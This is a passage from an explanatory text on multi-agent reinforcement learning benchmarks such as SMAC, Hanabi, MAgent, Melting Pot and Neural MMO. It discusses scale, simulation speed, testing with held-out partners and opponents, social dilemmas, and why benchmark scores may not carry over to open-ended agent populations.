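| Communication | None, except through visible behaviour | Hints, which cost tokens, and the choice of action | None, except through visible behaviour |
| Reward | Shared, for damage, kills and victory | Shared, for cards played | Individual, for attacks and kills |
| Opponent | A scripted army | None | Another learning army |
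| Episode end | One army is dead or time runs out | Five full stacks, three lost lives, or one last turn each after the deck runs out | One army is dead or 1,000 steps have passed |
| Usual score | Win rate | Average points out of 25 | Total reward, or win rate against another trained army |

MAgent differs from the other two in the reward row. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, a research group's guide to common benchmarks, calls a task cooperative if all agents receive the same reward at every step, competitive if one agent gains at another's expense, and "collaborative" if agents want the same outcome but earn separate rewards. SMAC and Hanabi are both cooperative by the first definition. The guide doesn't cover MAgent, but by its definitions Battle is roughly collaborative within each army and competitive between the two.

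### Four meanings of scale

When researchers say that a multi-agent system is large, they may mean any of four things:

- The number of bodies in the world. The SMAC map 2c_vs_64zg has 66 units, but only two of them learn.
- The number of separately learned policies. An army of 81 soldiers with one shared network has a single learned policy, even if identity numbers let the soldiers behave differently. A two-player Hanabi game between agents from different training runs has two.
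- The number of partners who affect one agent. In Hanabi, everyone sees every action and draws on the same hint tokens, so each player affects all the others. In Battle, a soldier can attack only the eight squares around it. At most eight enemies can therefore hit it in one step, however many are on the map.
- The number of possible joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents who act at the same time.

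The last of these produces the most dramatic figures. In 27m_vs_30m, each of the 27 marines has 36 actions: four moves, 30 attacks, stop and no-op. In Battle, each of the 162 soldiers has 21. Ignoring limits on which actions are legal at a given moment, the number of joint actions per step is

$$36^{27} \approx 10^{42} \quad \text{in SMAC}, \qquad 21^{162} \approx 10^{214} \quad \text{in Battle}$$

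Hanabi has at most 48, because only one player acts at a time.

The limits on legal actions greatly reduce the number of joint actions. When no enemy is within range, a living marine can only move or stop, which leaves five actions per marine and about 7 × 10¹⁸ joint actions for the team, still far too many to check one by one.

### Why joint actions are a poor measure of difficulty

The table compares the number of joint actions and QMIX's win rate on five SMAC maps, using 2019 results from Samvelyan and colleagues. If the number of joint actions determined difficulty, maps with more of them should have lower win rates.

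| Scenario | Agents | Actions each | Joint actions | QMIX win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 70 | 4,900 | 58 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 14 | 7.5 million | 3 |
| corridor | 6 | 30 | 729 million | 1 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 17 | 2 × 10¹² | 97 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 36 | 10⁴² | 49 |

SMAC maps with more joint actions are not consistently harder. QMIX won nearly every battle on 10m_vs_11m and almost none on corridor, which has thousands of times fewer joint actions.

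One reason is that the agents never choose from the full list of joint actions. Each marine ranks its own 36 actions, so the whole team compares 27 × 36 = 972 values. With parameter sharing, a single network produces all of these values. If it learns from one marine's experience to approach an enemy before firing, the other 26 can use that lesson immediately. A larger team also supplies more experience per step. A full Battle produces 162 individual observations and actions at each step, while a turn of Hanabi produces one action. Much of this experience is repetitive because the soldiers are all in the same battle, but it partly offsets the difficulty of having more agents.

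Interactions are also local. The soldiers in Battle start on about 8% of the map's squares. If they were spread evenly, a soldier away from the edges would see about 13 others. A million soldiers at the same density would need a map about 3,500 squares wide, and each would still see about 13 others. Most of the extra joint actions differ only in what distant soldiers do, which doesn't immediately affect the soldier making the decision.

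Distant events can still matter later. If an army collapses on one side of the map, the winners can march across and surround the soldiers on the other side. On the standard map, this takes a few dozen steps. On the million-agent map, soldiers who started in opposite corners couldn't meet within 1,000 steps even if they marched straight towards each other, so the game would be more like many separate battles than one.

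A better guide to difficulty may be how many agents have to coordinate before any of them benefits. On corridor, six zealots have to block a passage. If each chooses at random among four moves and stopping, all six will pick a given action about once in 15,000 steps, and they have to block the passage for many steps. On 10m_vs_11m, two marines who happen to shoot the same enemy earn a little more than two who don't, so the team can improve gradually.

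Hanabi, by contrast, is difficult because the team has to learn a whole system of signals, and changing one part of it can make another part worse. The number of actions on a turn doesn't measure this difficulty. Bard and colleagues point out that the value of a signal depends on every other situation in which a player would send it. For example, a blue hint that means "play this card" in one position becomes less useful if the same player also gives blue hints to save cards.

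### Adding agents

Adding agents lowered learners' scores in Hanabi but made little difference in SMACv2. In Hanabi, Rainbow's average score fell from 20.64 points with two players to 15.26 with five. In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues found "no real change in difficulty" between evenly matched battles with five, ten and 20 units per side.

Each new unit in SMACv2 has its own health and weapon and mostly fights nearby enemies. The enemy army grows by the same amount, so a battle of 20 against 20 can break up into smaller fights resembling five against five. The balance between the armies matters much more than their size, and win rates were very low when 20 units faced 23.

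Adding a player to Hanabi leaves the deck and the eight starting hint tokens unchanged, so the team has fewer chances to give hints over the whole game and more hands to keep track of. But five-player Hanabi isn't necessarily harder, since the hat code, a way of communicating that Rainbow did not learn, scores better with five players than with two.

Samvelyan and colleagues noticed a similar problem in two older football simulations, one where a team tries to keep the ball away from its opponents and another where it also has to score. Adding players didn't make either task much harder, because most of the players hardly needed to coordinate. Success with a large team is therefore weak evidence of large-scale cooperation unless the task requires many players to depend on each other.

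### What simulation costs

Hanabi takes very little compute to simulate. Bard and colleagues put the time per turn at about 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so 100 million turns would take less than three hours. Training Rainbow for that many turns took about a week on a graphics card. Simulating the game would account for less than 2% of that week, so nearly all the time went on running and updating the neural network.

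SMAC is much slower because every battle runs the full StarCraft II game. Samvelyan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours per training run. At that rate, training one algorithm five times on each of 14 maps would take a single graphics card 23 to 47 days. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to test on only a few maps, even though the choice of maps can change which algorithm performs best.

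Zheng and colleagues wrote MAgent's engine in C++, which suits fast simulation, and let researchers set up games in Python. They published no speeds, so MAgent's computation per step is hard to compare with that of SMAC and Hanabi. MAgent's rules are also much simpler than StarCraft's. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that grid worlds with so many agents have to keep their controls and physics simple to remain practical.

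*JaxMARL* rewrites several environments, including Hanabi and a simplified SMAC called SMAX, so that the game and the training program can both run on a graphics card, which can run thousands of games at once. The table shows total steps per second with agents that act at random. The StarCraft rows compare the original SMAC with SMAX.

| Game | Original, one copy | Rewritten, one copy | Rewritten, 100 copies | Rewritten, 10,000 copies |
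|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 110,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 2s3z | 83 | 540 | 45,000 | 2,700,000 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |

A single game of Hanabi runs more slowly in the new version. The speed gains come from playing many games at once, and they shrink when each game has many agents. With 10,000 copies of 27m_vs_30m, each copy advances 19 steps per second, slower than the original. The original programs can also run several copies at once on a computer with many processors, so dividing the last column by the first overstates the speedup.

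The reported speed advantage of SMAX over SMAC depends on how many training runs share one graphics card. A single IPPO run in SMAX was up to 31 times faster than a run in SMAC. The developers also report that SMAX training is 40,000 times faster, but this applies when many runs share the card. In a simpler set of games, where agents are particles moving on a flat surface, the card completed 1,024 QMIX runs in 198 seconds, while one run of the older software took 70 minutes. That averages about a fifth of a second per run, though no single run finished that quickly. A researcher who needs one trained team therefore gains much less than one who needs a thousand, although having many runs makes it far easier to measure how much results vary by chance.

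Training time doesn't depend only on simulation speed. Hanabi gets through more steps per second than SMAX, but with versions of PPO, a run took about 450 minutes in Hanabi and 10 minutes in SMAX. Memory can also be a limit. Q-learning methods store past experience to learn from later, and this used so much graphics card memory that the developers left Hanabi and the largest SMAX battles out of their comparison of algorithms.

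The speed also requires the number of agents to stay fixed during an episode, because the software must set the size of every array in advance. If an agent dies, the program keeps its place and fills in a dummy action at each step. A simulation in which agents were born or arrived later would need to reserve places for all of them at the start.

### What the faster versions change

Researchers can copy Hanabi exactly because its rules are public and every move has a definite result. *JaxMARL* checked its version by replaying 10,000 recorded action sequences from the original software, and got the same positions and scores.

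StarCraft II is a closed commercial program, so anyone who rewrites SMAC has to approximate it. SMAX treats units as discs on a flat surface. It removes shields, gives the affected units more health to compensate, and leaves out medivacs, colossi and banelings, whose abilities are complicated to simulate. It includes only eight of SMAC's original 14 scenarios, and corridor and MMM2 are among those missing.

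SMAC and SMAX also reward winning differently. In SMAC's 27m_vs_30m scenario, almost all the reward is for damage and kills, so agents that act at random collect around 10 of the 20 available points. SMAX always gives half of the total reward for winning.

SMAX also has a better enemy script. SMAC's enemy units march to a fixed point. That wouldn't work with random starting positions, so SMACv2's enemy units chase the nearest opponent anywhere on the map. They can waste time switching between two opponents at similar distances. The SMACv2 script also uses information the learning agents don't have, so some battles may be impossible for them to win. The SMAX script uses only what each unit can see. In an equal battle, a team that copied this script could expect to win about as often as it lost, which gives researchers a standard for judging a low win rate.

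These changes may affect which algorithm looks best. MAPPO clearly beat IPPO in SMAX, whereas the two performed almost identically in SMACv2. The choice of benchmark could therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that seeing the whole battle during training is important.

SMAClite, Michalski and colleagues' imitation of SMAC, keeps more of the original's units and runs on ordinary processors. It needs about 100 megabytes of memory, compared with 600 for SMAC. The basic version is slower than SMAC, and each step takes more than six times as long in the corridor scenario. With an optional C++ component that stops units from colliding, steps take between 17% and 51% less time than in SMAC.

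SMAClite leaves out attack animations, so attacks land instantly. In StarCraft II, a unit can sometimes step out of range while its opponent is still preparing to strike, which makes kiting easier. Units also move around each other differently, and zerglings in SMAClite are worse at surrounding a line of zealots, so a line that holds in SMAClite may fail in StarCraft II.

Michalski and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training agents in SMAClite and then running them in SMAC without further training. The table shows average rewards, normally out of a maximum of about 20. "Before training" means the first saved version of the agents.

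| Scenario | SMAClite, after training | SMAC, before training | SMAC, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 20.00 | 3.09 | 8.96 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 18.10 | 3.13 | 9.33 |
| MMM2 | 24.63 | 1.87 | 6.70 |
| corridor | 20.25 | 3.35 | 4.48 |
| bane_vs_bane | 19.14 | 18.97 | 19.84 |

Training in SMAClite raised the reward in SMAC on every map the researchers tested, and they took this as evidence that the two environments require similar skills. But the agents lost most of the benefit of that training when they moved to SMAC. Training added only about one point on corridor, and bane_vs_bane left little room for improvement. The agents had learned some general skills, along with many habits that depended on details of the simulator. If such small changes to the physics can undo a team's coordination, its score in one version doesn't reliably predict its score in another.

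### Which kinds of cooperation and competition can appear

SMAC can show how a team divides up a physical task. Its agents can learn to focus their fire, protect wounded teammates or block a passage. They all receive the same reward, so no agent can gain at the team's expense, and a retreat that looks selfish is either a mistake or part of a tactic that helps the team. The enemy doesn't learn, so the benchmark can't show how two sides adapt to each other, though SMAX allows this by letting a second learning team control the enemy.

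Hanabi can show how agents build a language out of a limited number of hints, but because the players share a score, it can't show whether they would use that language honestly if their interests differed. Even a finesse, which works because one player misreads a hint, benefits the whole team. The software also removes some of the ways people communicate at a table. Bard and colleagues mention that human players can pick up cues from their partners' eye movements and how long they take to decide.

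Researchers can use MAgent to study agents with different interests. The Farama Foundation describes its version as a library for "battles or other competitive scenarios". Agents in MAgent's games have both fought over food and hunted together. When two armies are both learning, a tactic that works early in training may stop working once the opponents learn to counter it.

None of the three allows much bargaining, in which agents make offers and can accept, refuse or break an agreement. A SMAC or Hanabi team has nothing to divide, since every member receives the full reward. In Battle, soldiers can't send offers or transfer rewards, and the scoring discourages peace. According to the Farama Foundation, each soldier loses 0.005 points per step, so everyone would lose 5 points in a truce that lasted the full 1,000 steps. Killing an enemy earns 5 points. If trained armies always fight, this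 is at least partly because the scoring rewards fighting.

To test whether agents can resolve a conflict of interest, a game must give them different rewards. In the Coin Game, which is also part of *JaxMARL*, a red player and a blue player each earn 1 point for picking up any coin, but if a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Two players who take every coin they can will average zero, while two who collect only their own colour will both gain. Each is still tempted to take the other's coins. SMAC and Hanabi can't create this temptation, because any action that loses points for a teammate loses the same number for the whole team.

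Agents can't leave their group either. A SMAC marine can walk away from a battle, but it stays on the team and receives the same reward as the others. A Battle soldier can't change sides or harm its teammates. Bard and colleagues observed that online Hanabi players often quit once a perfect score is out of reach, but the benchmark has no action for quitting. The predator simulation described earlier did let agents join and leave hunting groups, though the designers decided how each group shared its food.

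Researchers can change the rules between experiments. They can write new reward rules for MAgent, change the mix of units in SMACv2, or run Hanabi with fewer colours. The agents can't change these rules through their actions. A Hanabi team can agree on a new meaning for blue hints, but it can't give hints without using information tokens, change how many lives it starts with, or add a sixth player.

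## Testing agents with partners and opponents held out of training

An agent's score depends on whom it plays with or against. If an agent with policy $\pi$ meets opponent $k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected score is

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_k p_k\,J(\pi,k)$$

where $J(\pi,k)$ is its average result against that opponent. Anyone who reports a single score has therefore chosen a set of probabilities. In SMAC, one scripted enemy has a probability of 1.

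Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In one tournament, 60% of opponents play scissors, 20% rock and 20% paper. In another, 60% play rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors.

| Policy | Mostly scissors | Mostly rock |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −0.4 |
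| Random choice | 0 | 0 |

"Always rock" comes first in one tournament and loses to "always paper" in the other, although neither policy has changed. The random player averages 0 against every opponent, so it can't be exploited, but it doesn't win either tournament.

*Held-out partners* are partners or opponents that researchers use only for testing. They help show whether an agent has learned to play well in general or has only adapted to the agents it trained with or against.

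### SMAC with more than one enemy

SMAC's enemy units march towards the allied team's starting point. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *SMAC-Hard* that enemies that meet nobody on the way can get stuck there. Agents learn to hide at first and then pick off the stranded enemies one at a time. Many trained teams won this way on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so some of the later progress on that map may come from this trick.

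To test how far agents depend on a particular enemy, the researchers wrote two new scripts for 10m_vs_11m, one in which the enemies attack the nearest marine and one in which they attack the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all their battles after training against either script for 2 million steps. When the program chose between the two scripts at random, QMIX won only 36.88% and MAPPO 39.38%.

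The two scripts call for opposite tactics. If enemies shoot at the nearest marine, a wounded marine should fall back and let healthier ones take the fire. If they shoot at the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward and draw their fire while the others attack. A team facing the mix has to work out which script the enemy is following before it can choose between these tactics.

A policy's win rate against the mix can't exceed the average of the best win rates against each script, which here is close to 100%. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because agents lose time identifying the enemy, but longer training might close part of it. In the full SMAC-HARD benchmark, which mixes scripts written with the help of language models, QMIX won 68% of its battles on this map after 10 million steps and MAPPO won 57%.

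Deng and colleagues also trained agents in the original SMAC for 10 million steps and then tested them against SMAC-HARD's mixed enemies, which the agents had never met. On 12 of the 23 maps, all four algorithms had a win rate of zero. The table shows win rates, in per cent, on some of the maps. "Held out" means that the agents met the mixed enemies only in the test. MMM is an evenly matched version of MMM2.

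| Scenario | QMIX, trained on mix | QMIX, held out | MAPPO, trained on mix | MAPPO, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 96 | 4 | 64 | 5 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| MMM | 99 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 79 | 62 | 97 | 34 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99 | 34 | 99 | 41 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 79 | 75 | 99 | 45 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34 | 53 | 94 | 54 |

In the last three rows, agents coped better with new enemies on the harder maps. Deng and colleagues think three stalkers can beat three zealots in SMAC with a simple aggressive attack, which fails against other scripts. Against five zealots they have to learn to kite, and kiting works against almost any zealot. QMIX did better on 3s_vs_5z when it hadn't trained on the mix, so varied opponents can apparently make a good general tactic harder to find.

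However, SMAC-HARD's held-out test used new software and modified two-player maps as well as new enemy tactics. The transfer from SMAClite to SMAC showed that small differences between simulators can easily disrupt a team. Testing the team against the old enemy script in the new software would show how much of the drop came from the new tactics.

The map 2m_vs_1z, where two marines fight a zealot, gives a clearer example of dependence on one script. In SMAC, the zealot turns on whichever marine is attacking it, so the marines can take turns shooting and keep it running back and forth. SMAC-HARD's zealot sticks to one marine, which has to keep running while the other shoots. All five algorithms that trained against this zealot still had a win rate of zero after 10 million steps.

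In *AVA*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) also criticise SMAC for its "static" enemy. Their own StarCraft II benchmark, AVACraft, has three enemy scripts for each scenario and can switch between them at random. They asked StarCraft players to rate how much agents exploited bugs in the game, from 1 (most) to 5 (least). Three experts gave an average of 1.3 to agents trained by reinforcement learning and 5.0 to agents built on vision-language models, which choose actions from screenshots and text.

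These ratings support the worry about exploitation, but the experts watched AVACraft, not SMAC. The ratings may also partly reflect how badly the trained agents played. In a battle between two teams of three marines, QMIX won 27% of the time after 5 million steps of learning from images, while GPT-4o won 81% without any training on the game.

SMACv2 varies the units and starting positions, while *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the SMAX scenario fixed and varies several aspects of how the enemy fights. These changes test different things, so a team could do well on one test and badly on the other.

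### Ranking armies by direct matches

Battle in MAgent has no scripted enemy, so researchers often rank algorithms by having their trained armies fight each other, as in the 2018 mean-field experiments. *Starcraft+* introduced a similar setup for StarCraft II, in which learning algorithms fight one another instead of the built-in enemy.

Direct matches avoid the weaknesses of a single script, but the ranking then depends on who enters. Suppose army A beats army B in 70% of their battles, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. All three have an average win rate of 50%. Now a researcher adds a slightly modified version of C that gets the same results as C and wins half its battles against it:

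| Army | Average with three armies (%) | Average with four armies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 43 |
| B | 50 | 57 |
| C | 50 | 50 |

B is now the best army and A the worst, although none of the three has learned anything. This could easily happen by accident because papers often compare several variants of one algorithm.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, don't solve this problem. They give each competitor one number and predict the result of a match from the difference between two numbers. In the three-army tournament, A, B and C would have equal ratings, which would predict an even battle for every pairing, even though one army in each pairing wins 70% of the time. Readers need the result of every pairing to see such a cycle.

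Tests with held-out partners or opponents also need enough matches to distinguish skill from chance. Ma and colleagues had vision-language models fight each other 20 times per pairing, and GPT-4o beat Qwen-VL 13 to 7. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o would still win at least 13 of 20 matches about 13% of the time.

Even a complete table of pairings covers only the armies in the tournament. If they all learned through self-play with similar methods, they may share a weakness that none of them has learned to attack. Finding that weakness requires opponents from outside the group.

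### How Melting Pot builds a test

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, made held-out partners the basis of a whole set of benchmarks. A test works as follows:

1. The designers build a *substrate*, which is the physical setting of a game: its map, its objects and the rules for what happens to them. The first version had 21 substrates for between two and 16 players.
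2. Researchers train their own agents in the substrate, using any method and as much practice as they like. These are the *focal agents*.
3. The designers separately train a *background population* of bots. The focal agents never meet these bots in training.
4. A *test scenario* puts focal agents and bots into the substrate together. The focal agents can respond to what they see, but they can't train any further.
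5. The score is the average reward per focal agent. If $F$ is the set of $m$ focal agents and $R_i$ is the total reward of agent $i$, the score is

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The bots' rewards don't count toward the score. In *resident* scenarios, focal agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. In *visitor* scenarios, they are in the minority and may need to adopt the bots' behavior. A third kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to test what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

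A visitor scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) shows why agents can score higher by adopting a local habit. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, which they can replant as red, green or blue. The four focal agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other 12 players are bots that tend to plant green.

A berry's chance of ripening at each step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour, so berries ripen faster when more plants share a colour. If the field starts unripe and evenly divided among the colours, about 0.2 berries ripen per step, worth an average of 1.33 points each to a focal agent. In an all-green field, about 0.6 berries ripen per step, worth 1 point each. The total value to the focal agents is 0.27 points per step in the mixed field, 0.61 in the green field and 1.21 in an all-red field. They would prefer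 red, but four agents can't plant as fast as the other 12, so they do better to go along with green than to keep the field mixed.

To make a bot, the designers decide what it should do, train it with rewards for that behaviour, and then watch it play 10 to 30 episodes, rejecting it if it behaves differently. For complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and connect them with a short program. One such bot cleans a river only if other players are cleaning too.

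### A social dilemma

That bot is from Clean Up, a game in which players earn rewards by eating berries that grow near a river. The river gradually gets dirty, and the berries stop growing if it gets too dirty. Anyone can clean it, but players earn no rewards while they're cleaning.

Suppose five players would each eat 6 berries if nobody cleaned. A player who cleans loses the time to eat 5 berries, but the cleaning gives all five players 2 more berries each.

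| What the other four do | If you clean | If you don't clean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | 3 | 6 |
| Everybody cleans | 11 | 14 |

Each player gets 3 more berries by not cleaning, whatever the others do. But if none of the five cleans, they get 6 each instead of 11. A *social dilemma* is a situation like this, in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all do.

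### What Melting Pot found

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms for a billion steps on each substrate. They also trained *prosocial* versions, which shared the group's reward equally during training. To compare games with different rewards, they rescaled each scenario's scores so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The comparison included an agent that acted at random and *exploiters* that trained directly in the test scenario.

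Prosocial agents did worse overall, and in some games they were easy to exploit. One was a version of Stag Hunt, where each player can hunt a stag, which earns points only if their partner hunts it too, or a hare, which always earns points. If a stag is worth 4 points to each hunter and a hare is worth 2, agents that always hunt stags earn 4 with each other. But if three-quarters of their partners hunt hares, they average only 1, when hunting hares would have earned them 2.

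Two of the prosocial algorithms scored similarly to the selfish versions in training, but their test scores were closer to random. They had trained only with cooperators, so they hadn't learned how to respond to a partner who didn't cooperate.

The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random, presumably because selfish agents had no reason to start cleaning. Training for the group's reward can therefore solve a dilemma among agents who share that reward but leave them defenceless against agents who don't.

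The main score also doesn't count the rewards the bots earn. Leibo and colleagues measured these separately and found that the bots usually earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. A developer who cares about how an agent affects the people it meets might reasonably prefer one with a lower Melting Pot score.

In a game about keeping chemical reactions going, one algorithm did well in training and in the other tests but badly in scenarios where every player was a copy of the same agent. Its agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

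The second version of Melting Pot has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The algorithm that came last of the three in 2021 now came first, probably because Agapiou and colleagues added a component that rescales rewards during training. Prosocial agents still did worse overall and best on Clean Up. This time they were also among the best on Stag Hunt, where two of them had been so exploitable before. The reason is unclear because the agents, training settings and scenarios had all changed, but the earlier failure evidently wasn't an inevitable result of sharing rewards.

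Some of the rescaled scores are misleading. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good. If the random agent scores −50 and the best agent 2, an agent that scores 0 gets a rescaled score of 0.96. None of the agents had learned to cooperate, though cooperation would have earned them large positive rewards.

In one cooking scenario, the random agent came first because it mostly stayed out of the way of the bots, which were competent cooks. The trained agents, which had never learned to cook even with each other, interfered with the bots, and their clumsiness did more harm because their partners were good.

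### New tasks, maps and opponents in Neural MMO

Melting Pot changes an agent's partners and opponents but keeps the setting familiar. Neural MMO 2.0 (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) can also change the map and the agent's goal. It puts 128 agents into a computer-generated world inspired by large online role-playing games. They have to find food and water, and they can fight, practise professions such as fishing, and trade on a shared market.

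Each agent receives a task at the start, such as reaching a place, defeating other agents or acquiring an item. A short piece of code defines the task, and a language model turns this code into a list of numbers. The agent's network receives these numbers along with its observations. An agent can therefore attempt a task it was not trained on, if the task's code resembles code from its training.

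*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with over 200 participants and submissions. The organisers provided 1,297 training tasks and tested agents on 63 harder ones. About 22% of the test tasks used a type of goal from training, but only 2% matched a training task exactly.

The contest had two rounds. In the first, copies of one submission controlled all 128 agents. In the second, nine submissions shared each world, controlling 14 agents each, and an untrained program controlled the other two agents. The second round used 256 maps that nobody had trained on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the five leading submissions and the organisers' baseline.

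| Submission | With copies of itself | With rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09 | 25.21 |
| Yao Feng | 16.56 | 24.88 |
| Saidinesh | 10.65 | 12.56 |
| Mori | 8.84 | 10.61 |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14 | 10.07 |
| Baseline | 5.98 | 6.39 |

Takeru completed nearly 50% more tasks when it played with rival submissions than when it played with copies of itself. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents hinder an agent, and that a strong submission's toughest opponents are its own copies. The two rounds also used different maps, which may explain some of the difference.

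The submissions stayed in the same order, so changing the opponents doesn't always change a ranking. It did change how far ahead the winner seemed to be. Takeru completed 2.9 times as many tasks as the baseline in the first round and 3.9 times as many in the second. The organisers' headline figure, a fourfold improvement, comes from the second round, which included rivals.

Even the winners failed about three-quarters of the tasks. In the first round, the rankings by tasks completed and by survival time were also closely correlated (0.91), so the contest may have tested survival more than the ability to handle unfamiliar goals. It didn't test much cooperation either. Both winning teams stopped their agents from giving away items or gold because doing so didn't help them complete their tasks.

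### Do held-out partners resemble real ones?

A held-out group can be large and varied without resembling the partners an agent will meet in use. Suppose an agent averages 0.9 out of 1 with its test partners, but 30% of its real partners do things that no test partner does. If it scores 0 with those partners and 0.9 with the rest, its real average is 0.63. Adding test partners doesn't help if the new ones also lack those behaviours. For example, a thousand rock-paper-scissors bots with different habits that all favour rock are a poor test of how an agent plays against opponents that favour paper or scissors.

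Melting Pot's designers choose each bot's behaviour in advance and reject bots that behave differently. This makes failures easier to explain, but it is also a serious problem because the tests cover only behaviour that the designers thought of. Neural MMO gets its opponents from rival teams, so no single person decides how they play. But the five leading teams all modified the organisers' baseline, so their agents may have more in common than agents built from scratch.

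One reply is to use human data. If an agent will work with people, researchers can test it with people or with bots trained on human games, like the human-like bots for Hanabi. These test partners are more realistic, but they only represent people similar to those in the data. Results with the Hanabi bots, for example, may not predict how well an agent plays with beginners who don't know the H-group conventions.

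Researchers can also search for the worst case by training an opponent solely to lower the tested agent's score. This estimates $\min_k J(\pi,k)$ without having to guess which opponents are common. In rock-paper-scissors, the search would quickly show that an agent that always plays rock can lose every game, even if it did well in a tournament full of scissors players.

However, failing to find a weakness is little evidence that none exists. Melting Pot's exploiters served a similar purpose, training directly in the test scenarios to earn as much reward as they could. In several scenarios of a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, the first exploiters did no better than random. Agapiou and colleagues then trained others with a different algorithm, and these did very well, which showed that the first had missed a way to earn more.

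Searching for the worst case also makes less sense in cooperative games. The worst possible Hanabi partner deliberately plays the wrong cards until the team loses, and no agent can score well with it. Researchers therefore have to limit the search to reasonable partners, and what counts as reasonable again depends on the designer's judgment.

The third approach is to sample opponents more widely. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this idea to training. An agent that trained only against the competition's standard opponent learned little beyond how to beat that opponent, so the developers built a pool of 25 opponents: the standard one, plus eight saved versions of each of three agents with different playing styles. The agent played a random member of the pool in each episode, and newer versions of the agent gradually replaced old members.

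The same method can supply opponents for tests. *SLICR* (2026) extended SMAC-HARD with enemy teams that were trained and then frozen, so researchers no longer have to write every enemy by hand. But agents from similar training programs may all miss the same tactics, as the high-entropy Hanabi agents all missed human conventions.

The best test depends on how the agent will be used. An agent that will face opponents with a reason to beat it should be tested with an adversarial search, because those opponents will also look for its weaknesses. For an agent that will help people, data from those people matters more than a large number of artificial partners. In either case, researchers should report results for each kind of partner, since an average can hide a kind that the agent can't handle at all. These methods work best when partners behave the same way after the test as during it. Partners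 who are still learning may not, because they can change in response to the agent, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*.

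## Why these results may not predict open-ended populations

An online marketplace where many companies run buying and selling agents would be an *open-ended population*, a group of agents whose membership, behaviour, goals or ways of interacting can change without a preset end. SMAC, Hanabi and MAgent contain only *designed interactions*, in which the experimenter fixes the participants, actions, rewards and ending. The argument against predicting one from the other goes as follows:

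1. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of encounters.
2. In an open-ended population, success changes who is present and how they act. Owners run more copies of agents that do well and withdraw those that do badly, and other agents adapt.
3. An agent's score can depend on who is present and how they act.
4. A benchmark score therefore need not hold in an open-ended population, even if the agent itself never changes.

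In an open-ended population, both the probability $p_k$ of meeting each opponent and the result $J(\pi,k)$ against it can change with time $t$, so the earlier formula for an agent's expected score becomes

$$\text{score}_t(\pi) = \sum_k p_{k,t}\,J_t(\pi,k)$$

A benchmark score may not carry over to an open-ended population, but it does not always fail to. An agent that gets the same average result against every opponent, like a random player in rock-paper-scissors, keeps its score if only the mix of opponents changes. If the population changes slowly, researchers also have time to test again. How much this matters in practice depends on how fast real populations change and how sensitive agents are to the change.

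### Hawks and doves

Biologists use a game called Hawk-Dove to study how animals compete for food or territory. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4 points. A hawk fights for the prize, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two doves share the prize. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other is injured and loses 6 points, so each averages (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
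|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 4 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 2 |

If 10% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.5 points and a dove averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A benchmark that drew its opponents from this population would rank the hawk well above the dove.

Now suppose that agents copy whatever pays. If $h$ is the share of hawks, a hawk earns $4-5h$ on average and a dove earns $2-2h$. A common model of copying, the replicator equation, makes the share of hawks grow in proportion to their advantage:

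$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1-h)\big[(4-5h)-(2-2h)\big] = h(1-h)(2-3h)$$

Hawks spread until they make up two-thirds of the population, where the advantage disappears. The table applies the equation one step at a time.

| Step | Hawks | Hawk's score | Dove's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 3.50 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.74 | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.29 |
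| 3 | 62% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Eventually | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The hawk's policy has not changed, but its score has fallen by about 80%. The whole population is also worse off, although each agent that switched to hawk gained when it switched.

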